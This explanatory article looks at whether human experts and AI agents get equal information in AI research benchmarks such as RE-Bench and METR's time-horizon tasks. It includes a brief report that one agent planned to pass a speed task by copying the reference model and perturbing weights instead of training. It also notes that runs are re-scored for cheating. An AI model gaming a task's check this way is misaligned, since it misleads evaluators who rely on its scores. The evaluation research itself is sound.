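# Information parity between human experts and AI agents in research evaluation baselines

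## What a human baseline measures and what each side can know

A human baseline is people's measured performance on a task, which researchers compare with an AI system's performance. Studies of whether AI can do AI research depend heavily on these baselines. If an agent (an AI model that works through a task in many steps, running commands and reading their results) shortens a training run by two hours, readers can judge that result much better when they know that experienced engineers, given the same working day, shortened it by three. Such comparisons inform forecasts of AI progress and decisions about safety. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that many frontier developers have committed to basing their risk mitigations on measured capabilities.

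People and agents rarely come to a task knowing the same things. An engineer may have asked a colleague what an ambiguous instruction meant, or worked on the same code last year, while a model may have been trained on most of the public literature on the method. Information parity means that humans and agents have access to the same task-relevant information. Without it, a difference in scores reflects both skill and knowledge, and readers can't separate the two from the scores alone.

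### Running a comparison

A comparison needs a task and a rule for scoring it. Kwa and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, use tasks that consist of written instructions, starter resources such as code and data, and a program that gives the finished work a numerical score. In one task, from the machine learning suite RE-Bench, the participant receives a script that fine-tunes a language model and has to make the script run as fast as possible without changing its behaviour. The score is the logarithm of the script's final running time.

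Each side also gets a budget of time and computation. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tests how well models choose experiments, gives both people and models 40 hours of computation on one H100 GPU and 120 hours of wall-clock time. The size of the budget can determine which side does better. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that agents from 2024 and 2025 outperformed human experts on AI research tasks under short time limits and did worse under long ones.

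Baseliners are the people a study recruits to attempt its tasks. METR's baseliners had about five years of relevant experience on average and earned bonuses for finishing and for speed. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. In METR's basic scaffold, the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the cycle repeats until the model submits an answer or uses up its allowance. METR's agents attempted each task about eight times. For the longer tasks, the baseliners worked in the same computing environment as the agents.

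Researchers must also decide which human score counts. Jaffe and Sherburn use the best expert attempt on each task, while Kwa and colleagues, for RE-Bench, use the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Readers need to know all of this to interpret the result, but reports often omit it. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle images and text. Of the 49 with a human baseline, one stated a time limit for the people. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to report any important differences between the AI test and the human one.

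### Five channels of information

A shared computer and a shared budget leave open what each participant knows. Information about a task can arrive in five ways.

1. Written instructions state the task, its rules and its scoring. Jaffe and Sherburn, for example, forbid training on the validation data in every TasteVal task.
2. Hints point towards a solution and go beyond stating the task. *InnovatorBench* (2025) reports noticeably better scores on designing loss functions and reward functions when the hints contained the reference solutions.
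3. Answers to questions settle what the task requires or how the environment behaves. In the benchmark that Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) describe in *AppSci-Bench*, a model building an AI agent for a business can interview a simulated customer, who reveals specifics only when asked.
4. Prior familiarity is what a participant already knows about the specific problem, codebase or method before the clock starts. On issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it.
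5. Outside resources include the web and AI assistants. Kwa and colleagues report that RE-Bench baseliners had access to AI tools, and warn that this may have raised the human scores.

The line between clarification and hints is not always sharp. A friendly member of staff may answer both a clarifying question, such as whether the scoring program penalises slow code, and a request for a hint, such as whether a larger batch size would help. Other help has no scientific content and only removes an obstacle. In the two case studies of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), people repaired the scaffold, supplied credentials and set up the repository, but did none of the engineering for the agents. A human baseliner with a broken login would expect the same kind of help.

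### The same materials and equally usable information

The simplest rule for parity is to give both sides the same materials. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, adopts this rule and says people should have the same instructions, examples, response format and access to tools as the models. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022) applied the rule almost as strictly as possible. It showed people exactly the input that the models received, with minimal extra information beforehand, and recruited a new participant for every instance so that nobody could learn from one example to the next in a way the models could not.

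Humans and models can still interpret the same instructions differently. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) describes a test of natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. One misleading instruction asked instead whether two sentences had the same meaning. People followed the instruction and so scored 0 on inference. GPT-4 and another model, T0++, did inference anyway and scored 1. Both sides received identical materials, but the scoring favoured the models, which had disregarded the instruction.

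Models can also receive answers and fail to use them well. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) compares coding models that question a user about an incompletely described software problem. Two of them gained almost the same amount of information, 0.136 and 0.135 on a measure of how far the answers shifted the model's summary of the task, yet one solved 39.6% of the problems and the other 26.8%. The measure is crude because it captures how much the summary changed, not whether the change was useful. But *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect of the same kind with a more direct test. Models questioned a simulated client about a software commission and were then quizzed on what the client wanted. Of the initially hidden requirements that the client had fully disclosed, the models got between 2.8% and 6.4% wrong.

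The mismatch is wider between a person and a model because they start with different knowledge. A model has broad knowledge from training and can recall the syntax of hundreds of libraries, while a person has experience of similar projects and a sense of which bugs are likely and which shortcuts a reviewer will reject. METR's contractors stopped to ask what DVC, a tool for tracking versions of data, was. The 2024 models tested knew the tools but struggled with the larger context of a real codebase. When both are given the same repository, each receives some information that the other could use better.

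In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) separates what a system knows from what it shows in a particular test, and describes three ways to make a comparison fairer. Researchers can limit machines like humans, limit humans like machines, or give each side a differently designed task when equal conditions are impossible or undesirable. Zhou and Firestone used the second approach to study patterns of visual noise that image classifiers confidently label as objects such as a crossword puzzle. These labels look absurd to a person who can describe the picture freely, but when people had to choose from the classifier's own list of labels, they agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict.

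In a machine learning study, limiting humans like machines might mean not letting them ask questions. Accommodating the difference might mean paying people to read up on a field that the model already knows, or writing the model a guide to a codebase that the people already know. Accommodation is probably closer to what most readers mean by a fair test. It is also harder to check, because researchers can list the files each side received but can't measure how much usable information each side had.

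### What the extra information was worth

Parity in materials, at least, lends itself to arithmetic. Let $S$ stand for a score, $A$ for the agent, $H$ for the human and $I$ for information. Then $S_A(I_A)$ is the agent's score with the agent's information, and $S_H(I_H)$ is the human's score with the human's. A study usually publishes the difference between these two. Adding and subtracting $S_H(I_A)$, the score the human would have had with only the agent's information, changes nothing in the total but splits it in two:

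$$S_A(I_A) - S_H(I_H) = [S_A(I_A) - S_H(I_A)] - [S_H(I_H) - S_H(I_A)]$$

The first bracket is the gap at equal information. The second is what the human's extra information was worth to the human.

In a hypothetical example, an agent scores 0.50 on a task, people who can ask the task's designers questions score 0.80, and people who, like the agent, cannot ask score 0.65. The published comparison uses the first group and shows the agent 0.30 behind. With equal information, the agent is 0.15 behind, and the designers' answers account for the other 0.15.

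The 0.65 is hard to obtain because it requires a second group of people who work without the answers. The researchers cannot reuse the first group, since one attempt makes a person familiar with the problem. The formula also assumes that the researchers can put a person in the agent's position. They can withhold answers from a person, but they cannot give a person what the model learned in training, so the split works best for information that the researchers hand out.

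Equality could equally well mean giving the agent the answers. The published gap then splits along another line:

$$S_A(I_A) - S_H(I_H) = [S_A(I_H) - S_H(I_H)] - [S_A(I_H) - S_A(I_A)]$$

Suppose the agent scores 0.75 with the answers, which is another invented figure. It then trails the people by 0.05 instead of 0.15, because the answers raised its score by 0.25 and theirs by only 0.15. At 0.85, it would have come out ahead. If the answers didn't help it at all and it stayed at 0.50, it would trail by 0.30. The two versions of "equal information", with and without the answers, show the same gap only when the answers raise both sides' scores by the same amount.

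Economists face this problem when they split a wage gap into a part due to differences in, for example, schooling and a part due to different pay for the same schooling. Hlavac's threefold version adds an interaction term for the part that arises only when both differ. In the invented case where the agent reaches 0.75, with the informed human as the reference, this method divides the deficit of 0.30 into 0.15 for information, 0.05 for skill and 0.10 for the interaction. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) compares the interaction to instant coffee, which needs both powder and water, so crediting the pleasure of drinking it to either one is arbitrary. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, show with real and simulated data that the choice of reference group can change the substantive conclusion.

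Li and colleagues provide real figures, although their experiment compared two models on commercial software work. They gave GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash the same 100 commissions under three conditions and counted the programs that passed every test.

| What the model had | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client's incomplete request | 6% | 5% | 1 |
| The request and answers to its own questions | 49% | 39% | 10 |
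| The complete requirements | 75% | 71% | 4 |

A study that let Luna question the client but gave Flash only the request would report a gap of 44 points. The gap is 10 points when both models get answers and 1 point when neither does. With 100 tasks, the middle-row scores are uncertain by about ten points either way, so the differences among the gaps in the three rows may be due to chance, but the gains of 43 and 34 points from the answers are far too large for that. The middle row gives the models equal access to the client but not quite equal information, since each model got answers only to the questions it asked.

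### Three questions a baseline can answer

Which gap matters depends on what the reader wants to know. A reader may want to compare raw skill, meaning how well each side reasons and experiments from a common starting point. An information difference distorts that comparison, so the invented deficit of 0.30 is the wrong number. Either 0.15 or 0.05 is better, and giving both with an explanation of why they differ is better still. Treating the informed people's 0.80 as plain human ability would be a form of what *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation", the habit of scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence.

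A new contractor arrives with general expertise but no history with the project, and can read the documentation, search the web and ask the client questions. If an employer is deciding whether an agent could replace that contractor, a fair test gives the agent the same resources, including someone to ask. Preventing both from asking questions would simplify the experiment, but the task would no longer match the contractor's real job.

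A third question is whether an agent could replace an established team member. Kwa and colleagues use "context" for information that experienced employees use but that is missing from the task description and unknown to most outside experts, such as memories of past bugs or a sense of the organisation's priorities. The employer would lose this context with the employee, so the human should keep it in the comparison. The agent should have whatever context the employer could give it, perhaps old discussions and design notes. If the employer could pass on nothing, the relevant deficit is the full 0.30, even though at least half of it is unrelated to skill.

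The choice of baseliners often determines what a human baseline measures. *SciΠvot* (2026) tests whether models can recognise the correction that a senior researcher made at a turning point in a project. Its baseline comes from 13 doctoral students and postdocs who had never seen the projects. They learned about each project from its written record, as the models do, and had an AI assistant to explain it. They chose correctly in 182 of 248 cases, or 73.4%. A model that beats this figure is better than an informed newcomer at recognising the correction from a project's record. The baseline cannot show whether the model could replace the senior researcher, who had first-hand experience of the project. Burnell and colleagues, who want to place AI systems within the range of human cognition, propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample suits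 their purpose, but it would be a strange choice for a laboratory deciding who should run its experiments.

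## RE-Bench: experts matched to their tasks

METR released RE-Bench (Research Engineering Benchmark) in November 2024. It consists of seven open-ended machine learning tasks, and METR gave people eight hours for each. The benchmark is now too easy for the strongest models, but its human scores are still used, so it matters what those people knew when they earned them. METR relies on the scores in its later estimates of AI progress, and Google DeepMind compared one of its own models with them in a safety report a year later.

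Neev Parikh, a member of METR's technical staff, explained the design to the podcast host Nathan Labenz in December 2024, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?* METR wanted tasks with a high ceiling, so that strong participants would not run out of room, and a low floor, so that weaker ones would score something early on. It also avoided problems whose solutions were all over the internet, because a model might simply recall them. Kwa and colleagues describe the seven tasks that resulted:

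| Task | What the participant has to do | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Make a fine-tuning script faster without changing its behaviour | Running time |
| Optimize a Kernel | Write fast GPU code that computes a running total | Running time |
| Fix Embedding | Repair a damaged language model | Prediction error on web text |
| Scaling Law Experiment | Predict the best settings for a training run at least 50 times larger than any permitted experiment | Quality of the settings and accuracy of the forecast |
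| Restricted Architecture MLM | Build a language model without division or exponentiation | Prediction error on web text |
| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Turn a small language model into a useful chatbot | Share of answers that a larger model prefers |
| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | Get GPT-3.5 to solve contest problems in the programming language Rust | Share of 175 problems solved |

Participants start from a working solution, which scores 0. A reference solution by the person who designed the task scores 1. If $s$ is the participant's raw result, $s_0$ the starting solution's and $s_1$ the reference solution's, then

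$$\text{score} = \frac{s - s_0}{s_1 - s_0}$$

For the two speed tasks, the raw result is the logarithm of the running time, so equal steps in the score correspond to equal ratios of time. If the reference solution runs twice as fast as the starting one, a participant who scores 0.5 has cut the running time to about 71% of the original, or $1/\sqrt{2}$. METR deliberately made the first gains easy to find, and a participant with an unusually good idea can score above 1.

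The designer of each task spent a few days to perhaps a week on the reference solution and read up on the best techniques. A score of 1 therefore represents much more than eight hours of work by someone who knew the problem better than any participant could, so a human average below 1 does not mean that the baseliners were weak. The choice of reference favours neither side, because METR scores humans and agents on the same scale.

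### What a participant has to discover

The Fix Embedding task shows how much a small piece of information can help. A language model stores a list of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word) in a table called the embedding layer. The participant receives a model about the size of GPT-2 with a corrupted table, and a smaller model that works. They must reduce the larger model's prediction error on a collection of web text as far as possible.

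According to Parikh, participants know that the table is corrupted but not how. METR shuffled it, so the entry for "dog", for example, holds another token's numbers. Participants can recover the model's original performance by working out the permutation and putting every entry back. They can also make progress without working it out, for instance by substituting the smaller model's table after converting it to the larger model's dimensions.

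So the word "permuted" gives away a good part of the task. If a staff member let it slip, that would be a hint in the strict sense, because a baseliner could skip the diagnosis and go straight to the repair. A baseliner who had once seen a similar fault would start with much the same advantage without being told anything.

Optimize a Kernel has no such secret, but it requires experience, such as knowing how to arrange data in memory so that the chip can reach it quickly. A kernel is a small program that runs directly on a GPU, and this one has to compute a prefix sum, the running total of a function's values, over $10^{11}$ inputs. Participants get a simple, slow version and tests to check whether their own version is correct. They may write it however they like, but the best solutions used Triton, a language for GPU programming, as METR had expected. Parikh thought that people who had spent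 a lot of time on high-performance GPU code would probably do well. He also suspected that some of the knowledge needed to exploit a particular generation of chip was private, and so unavailable from search engines or training data.

### The same rules for both sides

Parikh described METR's aim as giving people and agents the "same exact environment and the same exact rules". Becker (2025), in *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, also speaks of making conditions as identical as possible. Joel Becker led the human baselining for RE-Bench, so the people who ran the comparison evidently shared this aim. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page about all of its timed tasks, states that people generally receive the same instructions and affordances (the tools and actions open to them) as the agents. The word "generally" allows for exceptions, but the page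 lists none.

Written instructions are thus the best matched of the five channels through which participants can get information. The experts and the agents could also use the web. Parikh believed that agents had web access on all seven tasks, though he offered to double-check.

Access to AI assistance was less equal. Parikh was "pretty sure" that people could use ChatGPT, and Labenz confirmed it during the interview. People used their own subscriptions, while the agents had no key for calling another model. Parikh doubted that this hurt the agents much. METR had tried letting a model propose several next steps and then rate them itself, with little benefit, and he had seen no evidence that access to another model would help.

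Both the human experts and the AI agents could check their scores while they worked. This feedback can replace many clarifying questions, because a participant who wonders whether the scoring program will accept a shortcut can try it and see the score. The exception is the Scaling Law Experiment, where the score stays hidden from the agent, as Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) notes. A misunderstood instruction would be harder to catch there.

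The closest thing to a hint that Parikh mentioned was for the agents. He thought METR might have tried putting relevant papers in a directory for them, but this did not seem to work well because the models made little use of the papers.

### Two ways of using the same access

People and agents used their resources very differently. Human scores barely changed in the first two hours, which Parikh attributed to people reading about common approaches and getting to know the problem and the code. The models wrote and ran a solution within about three minutes and had often made some progress within fifteen. The models could have downloaded a manual from Nvidia's website, but METR did not see them do so.

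The agents also neglected information closer to hand. When a command's output was too long for the model, METR's scaffold shortened it and saved the full version to a file. Parikh could not recall ever seeing a model open one of these files. On another METR task, whose instructions mentioned a local file documenting an interface, Kwa and colleagues observed that agents typically guessed how the interface worked and read the file only after an error.

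Labenz asked whether this was a weakness or whether the models simply knew enough already. Parikh thought it depended on the time available. Reading helped people later in the day, whereas models made quick early gains and then tended to get stuck repeating their first approach. METR's most effective remedy was to start again. The best of sixteen separate half-hour attempts did much better than one eight-hour attempt. Each new attempt began with no memory of the last, so these agents skipped the reading and also lost whatever they had learned about the task.

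Equal access to the web therefore helped the human experts more than the agents in 2024. A ban on browsing would have lowered the human scores and left the agents' scores nearly unchanged. This difference does not make equal access unfair, since researching a problem is part of the skill under test.

The effect of the AI tools is harder to estimate. Kwa and colleagues warn of an upward bias in the human scores but don't estimate its size, and other evidence from METR makes even its direction a little uncertain. Becker describes an experiment from early 2025 in which 16 experienced developers worked on issues from their own open-source projects, with AI tools allowed on a random selection. They took 19% longer when they could use the tools, though afterwards they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. But these developers knew their code very well, and some may have lost time explaining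 to an AI what they could have typed themselves. RE-Bench's baseliners were new to the code and had a day to finish, so the tools probably helped them.

Whether the tools belong in the comparison depends on its purpose. Labenz thought they did, and he is probably right if the question is whether an agent could replace a contractor. But they complicate a comparison of raw skill, because if the person's chatbot runs on a model like the one under test, the human score already includes some of that model's ability.

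### Who the experts were

According to Parikh, METR's baseliners included professional contacts with long experience of machine learning, graduate students from top doctoral programmes, and applicants for METR's engineering jobs who had passed earlier rounds of the hiring process. He also mentioned people from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, who did slightly worse than the professional contacts. The professional contacts generally produced the best results, and some had worked at leading AI laboratories.

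METR then looked at each person's background and chose a task to suit it. Someone who had done a lot of fine-tuning got a fine-tuning task. Most people attempted only one task, usually in a single eight-hour stretch. Parikh said that METR wanted to compare agents with as many experts as it could, and that it gave people tasks on which it expected them to do really well.

There is a good case for matching experts to tasks, because machine learning engineering covers several specialties and a competent engineer in one may be a beginner in another. Even Becker describes the RE-Bench tasks as beyond his own abilities. Someone who had never programmed a GPU would spend much of the day on the kernel task learning Triton. Their score would mostly reflect how quickly they learn a new language, which is a poor measure of expert work. Matching also compensates for the model having some knowledge of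 all seven fields. METR could not remove that knowledge, but it could find people who had the equivalent in one field.

If orientation normally takes one or two hours, a person who already knows the relevant methods can save up to roughly a quarter of the eight-hour limit. Familiarity saves less time when the difficulty lies in the puzzle itself, as in Fix Embedding, because knowing about embeddings does not reveal what METR did to this one.

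Because RE-Bench matches experts to tasks, its human average combines the scores of a different set of specialists on each of the seven tasks, while a single model attempts them all. No individual engineer could be expected to reach the average of the panel METR assembled. Labenz read METR's published graph as placing the models of late 2024 somewhere between the 10th and 40th percentile of the human eight-hour scores. An agent at the 40th percentile on every task would score below most of the specialists on each one, but could still beat any one of them over all seven.

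METR's method for longer time budgets widens this difference. To estimate a 16-hour human score, METR repeatedly drew two people at random from those who had attempted a task, kept the better score of each pair, and averaged the results, rather than having one person work for 16 hours. For 64 hours it took the best of eight people. Because people have different backgrounds, this procedure selects whoever happened to know the most useful thing. METR applied it to agents' runs too, but eight runs of one model all draw on the same training, so they differ in luck and approach and hardly at all in what they know.

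None of this shows that the human scores are too high to represent expert performance, and Parikh suspected they were too low. METR could not recruit many of the best people, who were at leading laboratories or specialist GPU companies, and he thought the best human performance might be substantially better than anything METR had measured. Kwa and colleagues add that METR probably did not match people to tasks perfectly. The baseliners seem to have been good specialists, some better suited to their tasks than others. METR could have measured how much this fit affected scores by giving a random subset of them a task outside their field, but with seven tasks and eight hours per attempt, that would have been expensive.

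The statement of contributions in the paper by Kwa and colleagues credits one author with both testing RE-Bench tasks and attempting them as a baseliner. It does not specify whether the author did both for any one task. If so, the author began that attempt with knowledge that an outside expert would not have had.

### No recordings of the human attempts

METR kept transcripts of everything the agents did but did not record the people. Parikh said that some participants might have been uncomfortable being recorded, that their screens might have shown sensitive material, and that METR wanted them to concentrate on doing their best. A person's work is also harder to capture than an agent's, which passes through the scaffold as text. For the people, METR instead has a log of the scores they checked along the way and, in some cases, notes on their ideas.

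These reasons are understandable, but without recordings nobody can now establish how much of a baseliner's code came from ChatGPT, or whether a search turned up a discussion of nearly the same problem. Parikh's account of the first two hours is partly an inference. The logs show that scores stayed flat, and he thinks people were reading and getting oriented, but they might also have been writing code that did not yet run. For METR's other long tasks, Kwa and colleagues report recordings of screen and sound, which reviewers used to exclude attempts that broke the rules on AI tools.

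A transcript can show how an agent tried to solve a task. In Optimize LLM Foundry, the trained model has to end up close to a reference model, as a check that the faster script still does its job. One agent planned to skip the training, copy the reference model and add small random changes to a few of the weights, which would have satisfied the check in almost no time. Parikh called this cheating, and also a failure to see that the point of the task was to keep training. Labenz could read the plan aloud because METR had published the transcript. If a person had misread the instructions more subtly, or got past a difficulty with outside help, the finished code might not show it.

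Neither Parikh nor Kwa and colleagues say whether METR staff answered baseliners' questions during an attempt, which is the largest gap in the evidence. METR's general statement about equal instructions and affordances does not resolve this, because a staff member's explanation of an unclear sentence could count as part of the instructions, as an affordance or as neither. If staff did answer questions, the baseliners had a source of information that the agents lacked, since the agents acted mainly by running Python code and shell commands. The advantage might have been slight on the kernel task, where baseliners could work out most of the rules from the tests and the score, but on Fix Embedding a careless answer could have given away the puzzle.

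### How the human average became a pass mark

RE-Bench originally compared scores directly. For their later work on time horizons, Kwa and colleagues needed to classify each attempt as a success or failure. They counted an agent's attempt at a RE-Bench task as a success if it reached the average score of human attempts at that task lasting seven to nine hours. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes with a given probability, usually 50%.

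Any advantage the people had goes straight into this threshold. Write $h_i$ for the score that person $i$ would have reached with the agent's information, and $d_i$ for whatever extra information added. With $n$ people, the threshold is

$$T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i + d_i) = \bar{h} + \bar{d}$$

so it rises by exactly the average advantage, $\bar{d}$. The effect on the agent's success rate can be much larger, as an invented example shows. Five people score 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.5, which gives a threshold of 0.7. An agent makes eight attempts and scores 0.35, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55, 0.62, 0.64, 0.66 and 0.75. Only one attempt in eight succeeds. Now suppose that AI tools and answers from staff had added 0.1 to each person's score. With equal information the threshold would have been 0.6, and four of the eight attempts would have succeeded. A difference of 0.1 in human scores has moved the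 agent from 12.5% to 50%, because so many of its attempts were bunched just below the line.

Three of the five people score below 0.7 themselves, because one excellent result pulls up the average. To pass, an agent has to match the specialists' mean score, which can be much harder than matching the typical specialist.

On most of METR's tasks, well-informed people would finish sooner, making the task look shorter. RE-Bench tasks have a fixed length of eight hours, so the experts' advantage only raises the threshold for success. Agents then fail more often at eight hours, which lowers the estimated time horizon.

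Kwa and colleagues also scored all their tasks with partial credit instead of as success or failure. This gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed only 4% of its RE-Bench attempts, a time horizon of nearly two hours. METR (2026) lists its original estimate for that model, which used thresholds, as 56 minutes. Kwa and colleagues think partial credit makes better use of the RE-Bench results but favors recent models, since averaging a score of 0.5 is usually easier than matching human performance half the time. The choice of scoring rule can therefore roughly double the estimate for the same work. An error in the human average would also affect the estimate through scoring.

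### Results from 2025 and 2026

Models soon closed the gap. Kwa and colleagues report success rates of 27% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 40% for its o3, both released in April 2025. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a table built from METR's public logs, gives 38% for GPT-5, 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added to its time-horizon results in February 2026. The Stanford table gives o3 19%, however, not 40%. METR re-scores some runs after checking for cheating, which may explain the difference. Small differences between models in this table deserve little weight, but the rise to 97% is far too big for such discrepancies to explain.

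The human scores have since been reused in settings that differ from the original. In November 2025, Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, omitting two that need internet access. It gave the model 16 two-hour attempts at each task and took the human results from METR's study. Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as its predecessors on two tasks, but its overall score stayed substantially below the company's alert threshold for AI research ability. If the model worked offline, as the omission suggests, it was compared with people who could browse the web and ask a chatbot. New human results would be expensive for the company to collect, and METR reported in January 2026 that only 5 of its own 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times.

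The human experts' AI tools, familiarity with the field and help from staff may have given them an advantage, which could only have raised the threshold. When a 2024 model failed to reach it, this advantage may account for some of the shortfall, but it cannot explain why Claude Opus 4.6 passes 97% of the time.

For newer models, the more serious doubt is whether the agents already knew about the tasks. METR had picked problems without well-known solutions on the internet, which in 2024 was reasonable protection against agents recalling answers. It then published the benchmark and transcripts of the agents' attempts. The training data of later models may include those transcripts, which show how other models tackled the same seven tasks and what is wrong with the embedding table. The 2024 baseliners had no such material to study.

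## METR's timed tasks: outsiders compared with people who know the code

In RE-Bench, METR fixes the working time and compares scores. On most of its other tasks, METR fixes the result people must reach and measures how long they take. People with an information advantage finish sooner, so the task counts as shorter and an agent that solves it gets less credit.

Kwa and colleagues combined RE-Bench with two other collections of tasks. HCAST contributes 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people between a minute and 30 hours. One 56-minute task is to write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, using rules inferred from examples. Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) contributes 66 tasks that take people 30 seconds or less, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password.

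### From working time to a time horizon

METR first sets each task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. If one person needs 30 minutes and another needs 120, the length is 60 minutes, while the ordinary average would be 75. The geometric mean suits these data because human times tend to differ by ratios, and it predicts agents' success better than the ordinary average does. Researchers estimated the length of 21 HCAST tasks that had no successful baseline.

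Each agent then attempts the tasks, and METR counts every attempt as a success or a failure. On HCAST, the agent has to reach the same target score that the people were given. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates an agent's probability of success, $p$, to the length of the task, $t$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is $h$, because $p$ equals one half when $t = h$. OpenAI's o1 had a 50% horizon of about 39 minutes, and its successor o3 had one of about 110 minutes. The horizon at 80% success is four to six times shorter.

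Human times enter this formula only through the ratio $t/h$. Suppose everyone had worked from notes that halved their time on every task. Every task length and every agent's horizon would also halve, with no change in what the agents did. The growth rate would stay the same. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled about every 207 days between 2019 and 2025, so a uniform halving would delay any forecast milestone by roughly seven months. The growth rate would change only if information shortened long tasks by a different proportion from short ones.

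### Tasks that an outsider can do

Outsiders lack context, which Kwa and colleagues limit to knowledge that experienced employees have and most outside experts do not. This excludes Python syntax, which outside experts know, and rules given in the instructions. A software maintainer can use context to find a bug quickly and to choose between a quick patch and a thorough repair.

METR deliberately wrote tasks that need little prior context. Each is a separate piece of work that someone can finish within a time limit, with instructions that run from a sentence to a few paragraphs and point to any documents the participant needs. METR says it made the tasks self-contained to be fair to both humans and agents. This also lets METR hire any qualified contractor to do them. But it makes the tasks less realistic, because most work in the middle of a large project depends on what happened earlier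 in it.

METR had at least one person complete each task to confirm that the instructions were sufficient. Many of these testers were its own staff, who might have known more than an outsider would, so METR left their attempts out of the human baseline. However, when a task had no successful baseline, METR estimated the human completion time partly from the length of the test runs.

SWAA is a special case because METR's own employees did the tasks, and the clock started only after they had read the general instructions. Otherwise, most of the recorded time for a two-second task would have been spent reading.

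### The conditions on HCAST

The HCAST baseliners worked in the same environment as the agents. METR recorded their screens and audio, and paid them bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other baseliners. Unlike the RE-Bench experts, they could not use AI tools freely, so their times are much less likely to reflect help from a model like the ones being tested.

METR ran the agents with general scaffolds, which it had developed on separate tasks, and used no task-specific prompts. None of the timed tasks requires talking to another person, as METR acknowledged in a January 2026 note on common misreadings of the results. The time horizon therefore doesn't measure how well an agent would do if it had to find out what a client wanted.

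Agents might still know some tasks from training. METR keeps most tasks private for this reason, but about 15% are public, including all the RE-Bench tasks it still uses. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) recalculated the horizons without the public tasks. Most models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the RE-Bench tasks were removed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply very good at optimisation problems. METR has so few long tasks that a handful can change the result this much even if the model never saw them in training.

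### What happens when failures are dropped

METR used 286 successful attempts out of about 460 on HCAST. It excluded failures, attempts that broke the rules, and attempts at HCAST tasks outside its selection of 97. Kwa and colleagues dropped the failures partly because measuring how people's success rises with time on every task would have required far more attempts. They also wanted to exclude failures that had no equivalent in a model. Some people lacked the expertise for the task, and others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps boredom or an interruption. The payment scheme encouraged guessing and giving up, because a stuck contractor could earn more by moving on to an easier task.

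Dropping the people who lacked expertise changes what the baseline measures. Suppose a task depends on an obscure networking tool. Two engineers who know the tool finish in 50 and 72 minutes, while two equally experienced engineers who don't know it give up after three hours. METR's method drops the two who gave up and gives the task a length of 60 minutes. That is a fair figure for people who know the tool, but a poor estimate for engineers in general, since two of the four hadn't finished after three hours.

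This makes tasks look shorter than they are and agents' horizons too low. Kwa and colleagues expect the bias to be largest on long tasks, where often fewer than half the baseliners succeeded. They also scored people the way they score agents, counting every failure, and got a human time horizon of only about 1.5 hours, even though METR paid people for up to eight hours per task. They consider this figure artificially low because so many people gave up for financial reasons.

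In an independent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The available data were not enough to test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger baseliners. If it did, the long tasks look too short compared with the easy ones, and the horizons of recent models have grown faster than the published trend suggests.

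### Where the minutes went

Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and noted how people spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. An agent reads the same instructions almost instantly, so taking in the same information required more effort from the humans.

People also spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they needed to know, such as how to set up port forwarding (redirecting network traffic from one port to another), even though METR had designed the tasks to need little context. Someone who had set up port forwarding the week before would have finished sooner, and most models can recall the command at once. A task's measured length therefore includes time that people spend recovering knowledge the model already has. An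 employer estimating how much paid human time an agent could save should include this time. But it distorts comparisons of reasoning ability, because looking something up can make a task longer without making it harder to think through.

Reading time may help to explain an odd pattern in the later data. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Advancing from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than advancing from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is roughly what one would expect if much of the variation in human time among short tasks comes from long instructions and awkward submission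 procedures. Checking this explanation would require timing reading and working separately.

### Maintainers and contractors on the same issues

To find out how much context matters, Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues (short notes that report a bug or request a change) from one of METR's internal repositories. These were real work, and the models could not have seen the solutions in training. One issue contained two unrelated requests, so METR split it, which made six tasks.

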